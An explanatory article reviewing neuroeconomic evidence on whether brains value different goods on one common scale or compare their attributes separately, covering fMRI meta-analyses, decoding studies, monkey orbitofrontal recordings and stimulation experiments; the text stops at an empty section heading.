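# Does the brain value options on one scale or keep their attributes separate?

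## What would it mean for the brain to value everything on one scale?

People and other animals have to choose between things that have little in common, such as food and safety, or money and free time. Neuroeconomics, a field that draws on economics, psychology and neuroscience, studies how brains make these choices. Much of its work assumes that the brain gives each option a single number for its worth and picks the option with the highest number. Critics reply that an option's attributes often stay separate, and that people can choose without adding them up. Designers of AI systems, many of which learn from a single reward number, face a related question.

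In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) describe a university choosing between two candidates for an assistant professorship. Candidate A has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The h-index and the teaching rating are attributes, properties of an option that bear on the choice. A selector who keeps separate numbers for a candidate's research and teaching is using a vector value, or list of numbers, while one who combines the two into a single number is using a scalar value.

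Turning the list into a single number requires attribute weights, which set how much each attribute counts relative to the others. Suppose one point of teaching rating is worth five points of h-index. Candidate A then scores 62 + 5 × 4 = 82 and candidate B scores 40 + 5 × 7 = 75. These totals are integrated values, and A wins. If a teaching point is worth ten points of h-index, the totals are 102 and 110, and B wins. Walasek and Brown doubt that any such weight exists. They think research value and teaching value are incommensurable, meaning that there is no higher scale, such as "academic quality", on which the university could judge that 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

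An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options, while a cardinal scale also shows how far apart they are. A common currency is a cardinal scale that covers unlike goods, though its supporters and critics define it slightly differently. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires only that the brain represent the size of the differences between options on one shared scale. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, also require that each option have a value of its own that doesn't depend on the alternatives. A brain signal that tracked only how much better A is than B would therefore meet Sripada's definition but not theirs.

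### From utility to a quantity in the brain

Histories of the idea often begin with the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 tackled a gambling puzzle. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected winnings (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet people will not pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that people respond to the subjective worth of money, which economists came to call utility, and that utility grows more slowly than the amount of money. If utility grows with the logarithm of the prize, and we ignore the player's other wealth, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $2. Hayden and Niv point out that a utility curve that flattens fast enough to explain this game does not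 fit people's choices elsewhere.

Later economists such as Francis Edgeworth understood utility as pleasure and hoped to measure it. Their successors wanted a theory that made no claims about minds. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from the theory of consumers altogether. Economists kept the word but generally took it to imply nothing about mental processes (Spurrett, 2018, *The Descent of Preferences*). They used it to describe compactly what people choose. In 1953, Milton Friedman gave the best-known comparison, that a skilled billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he may know none.

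An "as if" description of behavior can differ greatly from the mechanism that produces it. A giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, explains that the slug releases a hormone during laying that stops its mouth from moving. This mechanism involves no values, although one could describe the slug as placing a low value on that meal. A conventional chess program, by contrast, does assign a number to each position it examines and uses those numbers to select a move.

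Neuroeconomists proposed that the brain resembles the chess program in this respect. Hayden and Niv trace this assumption through work by Montague and Berns (2002) and Padoa-Schioppa (2011), among others. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) started from the economists' "as if" scale and concluded that a few brain areas appear to encode values on an actual common scale.

### Four claims of rising strength

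The claim that the brain uses a common currency can mean at least four different things. The weakest version is that people choose as if they valued everything on one scale. This version is only about behaviour, and it requires people's preferences to be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, because if A has a higher value than B, and B has a higher value than C, then A has a higher value than C.

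A bolder claim is that the same brain regions respond to many kinds of goods. Researchers usually test this in people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They repeatedly find responses in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. The ventral striatum receives dense input from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large role in learning from reward. Overlap in these regions is not enough to show a common scale, because each fMRI measurement pools the activity of a great many neurons. Food and money could activate different neurons that sit side by side.

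An even bolder claim is that the responses share one scale of magnitude. If a person finds a snack exactly as attractive as two dollars, the two should produce the same value signal. Pattern decoding can test this more sharply than overlap can. A researcher trains a computer program to read the value of one kind of good from the fine pattern of activity in a region, then checks whether the program can also predict the value of another kind. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) cites two studies that succeeded in doing this in the vmPFC, but points out that both used only rewards. A better reward is also more salient, meaning that it draws more attention and causes more arousal, so the program may have picked up salience instead of value. Punishments help to separate the two, since a severe punishment is highly salient but has a very low value.

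Single-neuron recording offers finer detail than brain scans because electrodes inside the brain pick up the firing of individual cells. Most of this work on value has been done on monkeys, in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the region above the eyes. The results do not transfer directly to human brain scans. Many studies treat monkey OFC and human vmPFC as the same area, but Petracca (2022) notes in *The utility of goods or actions?* that OFC and vmPFC belong to different brain networks and have few connections with each other.

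The strongest claim is that these responses cause choice. A signal can follow value without affecting the decision, so researchers have to interfere with the signal and see whether choices change. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), experiments with electrical stimulation have established a causal link between OFC activity and choice. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the inner part of the OFC in rats and found that the animals' choices between goods did not change. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The same treatment did disrupt the rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on the inner OFC, which shows that the method worked. Differences in species and task may explain the conflict, but for now the causal claim is much less secure than the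 finding that OFC activity correlates with value.

Value signals also appear well outside these regions. Petracca lists the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, which researchers often associate with goals and self-control. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, even mention the primary visual cortex. Some of these signals may direct attention or prepare movements. Others may belong to separate decision systems that each compute value differently. If so, a theory of choice has to explain what happens when their results conflict.

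Some of the four claims can hold without the others. Whether a person chooses consistently does not settle whether their brain has a single scale. Sripada stresses that inconsistent choices are compatible with one. A brain could place options on a single scale by a noisy process that depends on attention, and the person's preferences would then shift with the context. Their choices would violate the economists' "as if" model even though their brain used a common currency.

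### The "how else?" argument

Part of the appeal of the common currency comes from theory. Sripada calls the reasoning the "How else?" argument, because it is hard to see how anyone could trade off so many different goods without a shared scale. A brain with one scale needs n values to compare n goods, while a brain without one needs an exchange rate for every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 rates. For 100 goods, that is 100 values against 4,950 rates. A common scale also makes learning easier. If one of the 100 goods turns out to be worse than expected, the brain has to correct one value instead of 99 exchange rates.

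This shows that a common scale would be efficient, but not that brains have one, and researchers disagree about how strongly the argument supports that conclusion. Shizgal and Conover, who studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical brain stimulation in 1996, held that an animal can choose in an orderly way only if its brain places the worth of everything on offer on "a single, common dimension". In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett defends the weaker position that representing values could make selecting actions more efficient, and that evolution will favour it where the benefits outweigh the disadvantages.

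The count also assumes that the exchange rates are independent. If they are consistent, the rate between apples and pears and the rate between pears and plums determine the rate between apples and plums. A brain then needs only n − 1 rates, which is no more than a common scale requires. A common scale saves a lot of storage only when compared with storing every rate separately, and we need not assume that brains do this.

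An animal could also rank its needs in a fixed order, so that escape always comes before feeding. Spurrett objects that such an animal wastes opportunities, because it will give up any amount of food to avoid the slightest risk. A brain could instead compare options one attribute at a time. It would need only three weights to compare every pair among one hundred foods that differ only in taste, healthiness and price. Sripada would count this as a common currency too, because adding an advantage in taste to a disadvantage in price requires putting both into the same units. Much of the dispute is over whether a shared unit for attributes is enough for a common currency, or whether the brain must also compute a total for each option.

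### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose that option a has the attribute scores a₁, a₂ and so on, that option b has the scores b₁, b₂ and so on, and that each attribute i has a fixed weight wᵢ. One method is to add up each option and then compare the totals. The other is to take the difference on each attribute, weight it, and then add the differences. The two methods always agree, because

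w·a − w·b = Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ wᵢbᵢ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

If a teaching point is worth five points of h-index, the two candidates' totals are 82 and 75, so A leads by 7. Comparing them one attribute at a time gives the same lead, because A is 22 ahead on research and 5 × 3 = 15 behind on teaching. Someone who saw only the university's decision couldn't tell whether the selectors had worked out a total for each candidate or compared the two attribute by attribute.

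Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that this equivalence holds when each difference contributes in proportion to its size. He proved that with three or more attributes, people who compare attribute by attribute will have fully consistent preferences only under that condition. Ignoring small differences can make preferences inconsistent even with two attributes. Suppose three candidates have h-indices of 60, 52 and 44 and teaching ratings of 4, 5 and 6, and a selector goes by the h-index unless the gap is under 10, in which case teaching decides. The selector prefers the second candidate to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third, so giving each candidate a single score cannot reproduce these preferences.

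When choices are consistent, other evidence is needed to tell the two methods apart. One source is the order in which people look at information. Someone who totals each option should tend to study it whole before moving on, while someone who compares attributes should look back and forth between options. Response times and errors can also help. Evidence accumulation models describe a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold, and they predict how often and how quickly people will choose each option. A model in which evidence arrives one attribute at a time can therefore make different predictions from one that starts with finished totals, even when both favour the same option. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, locates the sources of that activity only roughly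 but tracks its timing to the millisecond, so it can help show whether signals about taste and price appear before any signal of overall worth.

### Reward, value and policy

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent, animal or machine, can learn from the consequences of its actions. A reward is a number that measures how good an immediate outcome is. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a situation or an action, so "value" here covers more than the worth of a single good. A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Many algorithms also include changes in the rewards the agent expects later. If a rat expects four drops of juice from a maze, then turns a corner and expects six, the error is +2 before it has drunk anything. The agent uses these errors to correct its values.

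Future rewards can be added up only if they are in the same units. An agent that seeks both food and safety needs some weight for each before it can sum them, and Hayden and Niv accept that these models presuppose a common currency of reward in this sense. They question whether the agent needs values when it chooses. It could instead rely on a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Some algorithms learn a policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, and never store a value for each action. Sripada replies that the rewards used to make those adjustments are already on one scale, so the agent still uses a common currency when it learns and lacks one only when it chooses.

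## What is the evidence that different goods are valued on one scale?

According to *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the standard view in neuroeconomics is still that the brain uses a common currency for choosing as well as learning. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans of people buying, bidding or gambling, and from recordings of single neurons in monkeys choosing between juices.

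### Different goods, the same regions

For *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009), Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people who were making real purchasing decisions about food, non-food goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single area within the vmPFC correlated with the value people placed on each of the three kinds of good.

Experiments like this need a measure of what a good is worth to each participant. Many researchers use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, in which a participant bids for an item and a computer then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant gets the item and pays the computer's price, not the bid. This gives people a reason to bid the most they would pay. If someone willing to pay $5 for a mug bids only $3, they don't lower the price, and they miss out on the mug whenever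 the price falls between $3 and $5.

In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher combined 13 such fMRI studies and found the overlap mainly in one part of the vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 studies in *The valuation system*. They found that activity in some regions, including the front of the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), rose with value in some experiments and fell with it in others. That would make sense if these regions responded to anything important, good or bad. In the vmPFC and ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value, both for money and for basic rewards such as food. This helps to answer the worry that the vmPFC follows salience.

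Clithero and Rangel's 2014 meta-analysis again identified the vmPFC and ventral striatum, along with the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's inner surface. When the data were split by type of reward, the vmPFC was the only region whose activity followed value for every type, according to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating. But *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies that all used the auction, with 731 participants in total, also linked higher bids to activity outside the vmPFC, including in the ventral striatum and parts of the right frontal lobe.

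With this many studies, the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a meta-analysis compares the locations of activity in different groups of people, which is even coarser than a single scan. Even at this coarse resolution, *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* reports only partial overlap in the vmPFC between value-related activity when people were waiting for money and when they were waiting for juice.

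### Predicting a person's exchange rate

If two goods share a scale, brain responses to them should predict how a person trades one for the other. Smith, Hayden and colleagues (2010) tested this with money and attractive faces in *Distinct value signals in anterior and posterior ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. Participants first looked at faces and sums of money in the scanner without choosing between them. Later they could pay to see a more attractive face. Each participant made about a hundred of these decisions, with prices from 1 to 12 cents, according to Duke Health.

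Activity in the front of the vmPFC increased with the attractiveness of faces and with sums of money, and this pattern was similar across participants. Slightly further back, the strength of the response to faces relative to money varied between participants and strongly predicted how much each went on to spend. Smith and colleagues concluded that this posterior area holds values in a "common, relative currency". One of them, Benjamin Hayden, later co-wrote *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*.

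Levy and Glimcher obtained similar results with food and money in 2011. Activity in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, tracked only the value of food, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked only the value of money. Activity in part of the vmPFC tracked both. Walasek and Brown, who are sceptical of a common currency, cite evidence that the vmPFC tracks people's exchange rates for both pairs of goods.

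These results support a single scale more strongly than overlap alone does. In the experiment with faces, the signals arose before people had to choose, so they were not by-products of making a choice. People whose responses to faces were stronger relative to their responses to money also spent more on faces, which suggests that the relative size of the two responses carried information about relative worth. But this correlation across people does not show that a face and a sum of money that are worth the same to one person produce equal responses in that person's brain. Separate groups of neurons for faces and for money could produce the same correlation if a later stage compared their activity.

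*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes a more direct test of magnitude, in which tastes in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced OFC responses over the same range. The review argues that the brain has a common scale but not a common currency, meaning a general reward signal, because an animal has to know that what it values is food in order to go and eat it. By Sripada's definition, the shared range would still be evidence for a common currency. However, pleasantness ratings are a weaker measure than choices, because people may rate warmth only against other warmth and tastes only against other tastes.

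### Decoders that cross from one kind of value to another

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used pattern decoding to compare lotteries that people read on a screen with lotteries that they heard through headphones. The 26 people they scanned chose between each lottery and a guaranteed 10 shekels (about $2.50). The researchers calculated the value of a lottery as

p × x^α,

where p is the probability of winning, x is the prize and α describes the person's attitude to risk. With an α of 0.6, close to the average, a 45% chance of 50 shekels has a value of about 4.7. The guaranteed 10 shekels has a value of about 4.0, so this person should usually take the gamble.

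Shuster and Levy then trained a program to tell high-value from low-value lotteries in one format and tested it on the other. At the points in the vmPFC where this worked, the program was right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This average leaves out the points where the program failed, so it overstates accuracy across the whole region. The points where the program worked in the most participants (85%) were towards the front of the vmPFC. Activity in the auditory cortex tracked value only for lotteries that people heard, and activity in a higher visual area tracked it only for those they saw. The vmPFC therefore seems to have a code for value that does not depend on whether people see or hear the information. Every lottery paid out in money, so the experiment cannot show that the code also covers food.

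Decoding across types of goods has found both shared and separate codes for value. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, describe earlier research that found a code for the value of food towards the back of the medial OFC, a code for the value of other consumer goods further forward, and a code for both higher in the vmPFC. These findings are consistent with the brain first valuing each type of good separately and then converting the values to a common scale, but scans of this kind do not show that the separate codes feed into the shared one.

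The most general code may also lie outside the vmPFC. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, a study that recruited 30 people, places it higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The code there carried over between choices about delayed rewards and choices about risky ones, and between choices people made for themselves and for someone else.

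A decoder can succeed without showing that two goods share a scale of magnitude. Shuster and Levy presented lotteries either aloud or on a screen, and sorted them into high and low values separately for each format. They also standardised the brain signals within each scanner run, which used only one format. Their decoder could therefore have succeeded even if every spoken lottery had produced twice the response of an equally valuable lottery on the screen.

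### Combinations that people like equally

Economists describe trade-offs with indifference curves, each of which connects all the combinations of goods that a person likes to the same degree. If someone likes 8 ml of a sugary milkshake exactly as much as 5 ml of it plus 2 ml of a fatty one, both options lie on the same curve. Combinations that the person likes more lie on a higher curve.

A brain signal for overall value should stay level along each curve and change from one curve to the next. This is a strict test because the fatty milkshake replaces much of the sugary one along a curve, so a signal that followed the amount of only one of them would rise or fall.

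Seak, Volkmann and colleagues ran this test on 24 people in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021). Each person first made 504 choices between combinations of the two milkshakes. The researchers used these choices to draw three indifference curves for each person, with five combinations on each curve. In the scanner, participants saw one combination at a time, and in half of the trials they also bid for it. Bids rose from curve to curve (rank correlation 0.57) but hardly varied along a curve (0.02), which confirmed that the curves captured people's preferences.

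Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the OFC followed the same pattern, rising from lower curves to higher ones without changing significantly along them. These regions also responded more to a preferred combination even when it contained less of one of the milkshakes, which a simple response to more sugar or fat cannot explain. This result was weaker in the midbrain than in the other two regions.

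Defenders consider this some of the best evidence that the brain forms an integrated value, because the signal matched each person's own way of trading one ingredient for the other. But finding no significant change along a curve is weaker than showing that the signal is flat, especially with 24 people. Activity in several other regions, mostly in the cortex, did change along the curves, as expected if they track the ingredients separately, but Seak and colleagues did not explore these regions further. Separate "sugar" and "fat" neurons within a single fMRI measurement could also produce a flat combined signal if their relative strength matched the person's preferences.

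The goods were also very similar. Participants received the two milkshakes half a second apart, so the drinks partly mixed in the mouth. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the brain combines the attributes of a drink than of how it compares a drink with money or safety.

### Is a pair worth the sum of its parts?

Cross and colleagues used more varied goods and asked whether the brain values single items and pairs on the same scale. They studied only 14 people, but scanned each on three days and collected more than 900 trials per person. Participants bid up to $20 for snacks, goods such as phone chargers and books, and pairs of these items. In the scanner, they chose between a sum of money and either an item or a pair.

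People valued most pairs at less than the sum of their parts. On average, each extra dollar of value in an item added only 73 cents to the value of a pair. The fitted equation was

value of pair = 0.83 + 0.73 × value of first item + 0.73 × value of second item,

so two items worth $4 each made a pair worth about $6.67. For two copies of the same item, each extra dollar added only 61 cents. This does not count against a common scale, because a second snack may well be worth less to someone who already has one.

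The brain data partly support the view that different goods are valued on one scale. Cross and colleagues found no region that represented the value of only single items or only pairs. In several frontal regions, a decoder trained on single items could predict the values of pairs, and vice versa. In the vmPFC and OFC, only the prediction from single items to pairs was reliable.

The size of the signal was harder to reconcile with a fixed scale. In the vmPFC and two other regions, activity changed less with value for pairs than for single items. vmPFC activity also fitted people's bids better when the researchers expressed each bid relative to other bids of the same type. The average bid was $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair. A $4 single food is therefore above average and a $4 pair is below average, so a relative signal would differ between them even though they are worth the same.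 Single items and pairs appeared in random order, so the brain must have adjusted from one trial to the next.

Cross and colleagues conclude that the brain reuses the same code but rescales it to the context, which rules out a common currency with fixed units. Their conclusion still allows a looser version, because a scale that stretches or shrinks can rank the options within each context. Rescaling also makes sense given the brain's limited range of activity. It is harder to explain how such a scale would compare options from different contexts, such as a $4 snack and a $4 pair of items. Participants never made that choice, because the alternative was always an amount of money equal to their median bid for that type of option. If the brain treats such a choice as a single context, it may put both options back on the same scale.

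### Neurons that follow value across juices

Recordings from single neurons avoid the pooling that complicates brain scans. In a 2006 experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The monkeys' choices showed how much they valued one juice relative to the other. Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that usually prefers grape juice to apple juice but is equally likely to take one unit of grape or three of apple, which means it values grape juice three times as much per unit.

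The recordings revealed three groups of neurons, which Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis calls offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells. The activity of an offer value cell varies with the value of one of the juices on offer. The activity of a chosen juice cell depends on which juice the monkey picked, whatever the amount. Chosen value cells come closest to representing value in a common currency, because their activity varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey picks. In the example, such a cell should respond equally to one unit of grape and three of apple, but differently to two of grape or six of apple.

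Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then gave monkeys three juices in different pairings. A neuron's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was available. Hayden and Niv's stricter definition of a common currency requires this independence.

These findings are among the clearest single-cell evidence for a shared scale, and many laboratories have since found similar signals. But the experiments used only juices. The activity of chosen value cells also depends on which option the monkey takes, so it may partly result from the decision rather than contribute to it. Offer value cells are better candidates for an input to the decision, but each tracks the value of only one juice, so the brain still has to compare the two. Critics add that some of these cells may respond to separate attributes, and that the design of a task can make other signals look like value.

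### Changing choices with electrical stimulation

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested whether these neurons influence choice. An electrode cannot stimulate only the grape neurons, because the neurons for different juices lie mixed together in the OFC. The researchers got around this by using the way offer value cells adjust to the range of values on offer.

Suppose the value of the grape offers ranges from 0 to 10 during a session and the value of the apple offers ranges only from 0 to 5. If both groups of neurons use their full range of activity, the same increase in firing represents twice as much value in the grape neurons as in the apple neurons. A weak current that excites both groups equally should therefore raise the value of grape more than that of apple and make the monkey choose grape more often. As predicted, weak currents biased choices towards the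 juice with the wider range of values. Strong currents disrupted the neurons' normal activity and made choices more erratic.

Defenders have good reason to value this result, because the theory predicted which juice would benefit. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, from the same laboratory, describes it as evidence that offer values in the OFC are causally linked to choices. The result is hard to explain if the OFC only registers decisions made by other regions. But it also depends on neurons that change their units from one session to another, as the vmPFC signals seemed to do for single items and pairs.

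When Gardner and colleagues inactivated parts of the OFC in rats, the animals still chose normally. This does not directly contradict the stimulation results, because stimulation tests whether activity in a region can influence a choice, while inactivation tests whether the animal needs that region to choose. The OFC could contribute to choices when it is working, even if other regions can take over when it is not.

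Evidence from people with brain damage is less specific. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such cases, links damage to the vmPFC with indecision and poor financial decisions, which would be expected if the region held the values that people compare. These patients may also show apathy and poor judgment in general, so their difficulties with money could have causes other than the loss of a common scale.

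## Do neurons represent whole options or their separate attributes?

A neuron that fires more when more grape juice is offered could be tracking the value of the whole offer or just one of its attributes. To tell these apart, researchers need options whose attributes vary independently, and it helps to know which attribute the animal is considering at each moment. For *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) designed a task for monkeys that provides both.

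### Separate bars for sweetness and probability

Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in their probability of arriving. Each option appeared on a screen as a pair of coloured bars. Their heights showed sweetness on the left and probability on the right, each at one of five levels. The monkeys could look at the bars for up to five seconds while a camera tracked their eyes.

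The colour of a bar showed how to read its height. Blue and yellow bars were taller for better drinks, while magenta and green bars were taller for worse ones. If both bars of one option follow the first rule and both bars of the other follow the second, a monkey can still easily combine the two bars within each option. But it can't compare the two sweetness bars by height, because a tall bar means a sweet drink in one option and a bland drink in the other. If instead both sweetness bars follow the first rule and both probability bars follow the second, comparing sweetness becomes easy, but combining the two bars of a single option becomes harder.

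Perkins and Rich first examined trials in which one drink was both sweeter and more likely to arrive, so there was a right answer. Both monkeys made more errors than usual when the matching bars followed opposite rules, but not when the rules differed within each option. After looking at one bar, they most often looked next at the matching bar of the other option, which is also consistent with comparing matching bars across options.

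A weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted the monkeys' choices better than a product of the two, so the choices alone could not show whether the monkeys compared the options' total values or their separate attributes.

### What the neurons tracked

Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 OFC neurons during the task. At any moment, about 10% responded in the same direction to both the sweetness and the probability of the option the monkey went on to choose, as a neuron for integrated value should. Almost none did this for the rejected option. Between 20% and 30% responded to only one attribute. Perkins and Rich set their thresholds so that chance would produce each pattern equally often, so a stricter test for integrated value does not explain why fewer neurons showed that pattern.

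Early in a trial, up to 20% of the neurons tracked the better or worse sweetness, or the better or worse probability, regardless of which option it belonged to. About half a second later, neurons more commonly tracked the attributes of the chosen or rejected option. Signs that neurons combined the two attributes appeared late and only for the chosen option, so Perkins and Rich suggest that these signals reflect the drink the monkey expects after deciding.

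Signs of a comparison emerged only when the researchers took the monkeys' gaze into account. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar, neurons tended to fire more if that attribute was good and less if the matching attribute of the other option was good. The other attribute of the option it was looking at made no detectable difference. An invented neuron of this kind might follow the rule

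firing = 10 + 2 × attribute looked at − 1 × matching attribute of the other option.

If the two sweetness levels are 4 and 2, this neuron fires at 16 while the monkey looks at the sweeter drink and at 10 while it looks at the other. On average, the real neurons showed a similar reversal when the monkeys switched their gaze between options. Perkins and Rich also simulated neurons that ignored gaze, and fewer than 1.5% of them appeared to follow it, so the monkeys' habit of looking at good attributes first cannot explain the result. But no more than about 10% of the real neurons passed the threshold for any one of these gaze-related signals at a given moment, so the evidence depends heavily on averages across the whole group.

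The main results held in both monkeys, but both had long practice at a task that showed matching attributes as separate bars, which may encourage comparing them one at a time. Perkins and Rich discuss another experiment in which monkeys saw the attributes one by one. When the first two belonged to the same option, OFC neurons responded to them together, as if integrating them. The task also cannot show how monkeys choose between options that have no attributes in common. Perkins and Rich suggest that such choices may require integrated values, and note that the evidence for comparing integrated values is stronger in the vmPFC than in the OFC.

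The results also don't rule out a common currency in Sripada's looser sense. The neurons tended to follow whichever attribute the monkey was looking at. A neuron would still represent both attributes in a shared unit if it responded equally to advantages in sweetness and probability that the monkey valued equally. The experiment does not establish whether any neuron does this.

### Attributes in human brain scans

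Research on people also points to separate codes for attributes, along with a signal that combines them. *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value* (Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel, 2013) describes an experiment in which 36 people who knew no Korean rated T-shirts with Korean words on them. They had first rated the look of each word and, separately, the meaning of its English translation. They then learned what half of the words on the shirts meant. In the scanner, they could judge those shirts by both looks and meaning, and the rest by looks alone. Meaning had almost four times the weight of looks in their ratings (0.66 against 0.17).

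Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, tracked how much people liked the look of a word, while activity in a language area in the left temporal lobe tracked how much they liked its meaning. Activity in the vmPFC tracked both, and was linked to activity in the language area only when people knew what the words meant. We would expect this if specialised areas compute the value of each attribute and send the results to the vmPFC.

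The two areas were less cleanly separated than this summary suggests. The language area did not respond significantly more to the value of meaning than to the value of looks, and the fusiform signal was too weak to detect reliably when people could judge only by looks. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the vmPFC signal could come from two adjacent sets of neurons, one for looks and one for meaning.

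Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017) took a similar approach to food in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*. They scanned 23 people who bid up to $3 for each of 56 foods, then asked them to estimate how much fat, sodium, carbohydrate, sugar, protein and vitamins each food contained. Participants did not know about these questions while bidding. Of the 64 possible combinations of the six estimates, the combination of fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins best predicted the bids. People's beliefs about these nutrients predicted their bids better than calories or the foods' actual nutrient content did.

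A decoder could read all four nutrients from activity in the lateral OFC, towards the sides of the brain, but not from the medial OFC, nearer the middle. It could read overall value from both. While people considered a food, activity in the medial value area also became more strongly correlated with activity in the lateral areas that carried nutrient information. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the medial OFC combines information about nutrients into a value, but these correlations do not show which way the information travels.

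Decoding an attribute from brain activity does not show that the brain uses it to compute value. The researchers could also decode information about all four nutrients from the primary visual cortex, perhaps because foods with different nutrients look different. Appearance is less likely to explain the result in the lateral OFC, where they found no information about simple visual features such as brightness and contrast.

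The OFC also represents which reward is coming, separately from its value. Researchers have tested this with fMRI adaptation, in which a brain area responds less when the information it represents is repeated. They linked each of several foods to two pictures and controlled for how much people valued the foods. An area towards the back of the medial OFC represented the expected food regardless of which picture predicted it. Another area, further forward and to the side, represented the food only in connection with a particular picture. A brain that stored only an option's total value would lose this information about the reward's identity, which an animal would need if it were hungry but not thirsty.

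Patterns of activity in the vmPFC, the region most closely associated with overall value, also carry information about individual attributes. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* found that in food choices, these patterns carried information about taste and healthiness. In choices about sharing money, they carried information about the amount for oneself, the amount for the other person and the fairness of the split.

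*Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews evidence that damage to the vmPFC and OFC affects some value judgments more than others. People with this damage gave less weight than others to the competence of political candidates, but about the same weight to their attractiveness. In another task, they chose correctly between unfamiliar objects when they could add up the values of the parts, but had trouble when the value depended on a particular combination of two parts. If the vmPFC simply added up attributes, the damage should have made them worse at adding. The damaged regions may instead matter most when the value of one attribute depends on another, as when salt improves soup but spoils tea.

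### How one population can carry both

Supporters and critics of a common currency can disagree about what the same neurons represent. Many OFC neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a combination of things. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) list responses to a reward's identity and location, the animal's chosen action and confidence, and the rules of the task. A group of such neurons can represent an option's total value even if no single neuron does.

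Suppose a monkey values one extra level of sweetness as much as one extra level of probability. Option A has a sweetness level of 4 and a probability level of 1, and option B has a sweetness level of 1 and a probability level of 4, so the monkey likes them equally. Two neurons each respond to both attributes, but in different proportions.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 4 | 1 |
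| Probability level | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron 1: 2 × sweetness + probability | 9 | 6 |
| Neuron 2: sweetness + 2 × probability | 6 | 9 |
| Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | 15 | 15 |

Neither neuron represents the value of the options, because each responds differently to two options that the monkey likes equally. But a third neuron that adds their activity receives a total of 15 for either option. This sum always equals three times the sweetness plus three times the probability level, so it ranks every pair of options as the monkey would.

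The attributes can still be recovered from the two neurons. Doubling the activity of neuron 1, subtracting that of neuron 2 and dividing by 3 gives the sweetness, which is 4 for option A and 1 for option B. A critic can therefore say that the neurons keep the attributes separate, and a supporter can say that they encode a scalar value.

But the same two neurons also encode quantities that the monkey has no use for. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's gives the sweetness minus the probability level, which is 3 for option A and −3 for option B. A researcher could decode this number as easily as the value. Finding a scalar in a population therefore shows that other parts of the brain could read it, but not that they do.

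### Two model networks

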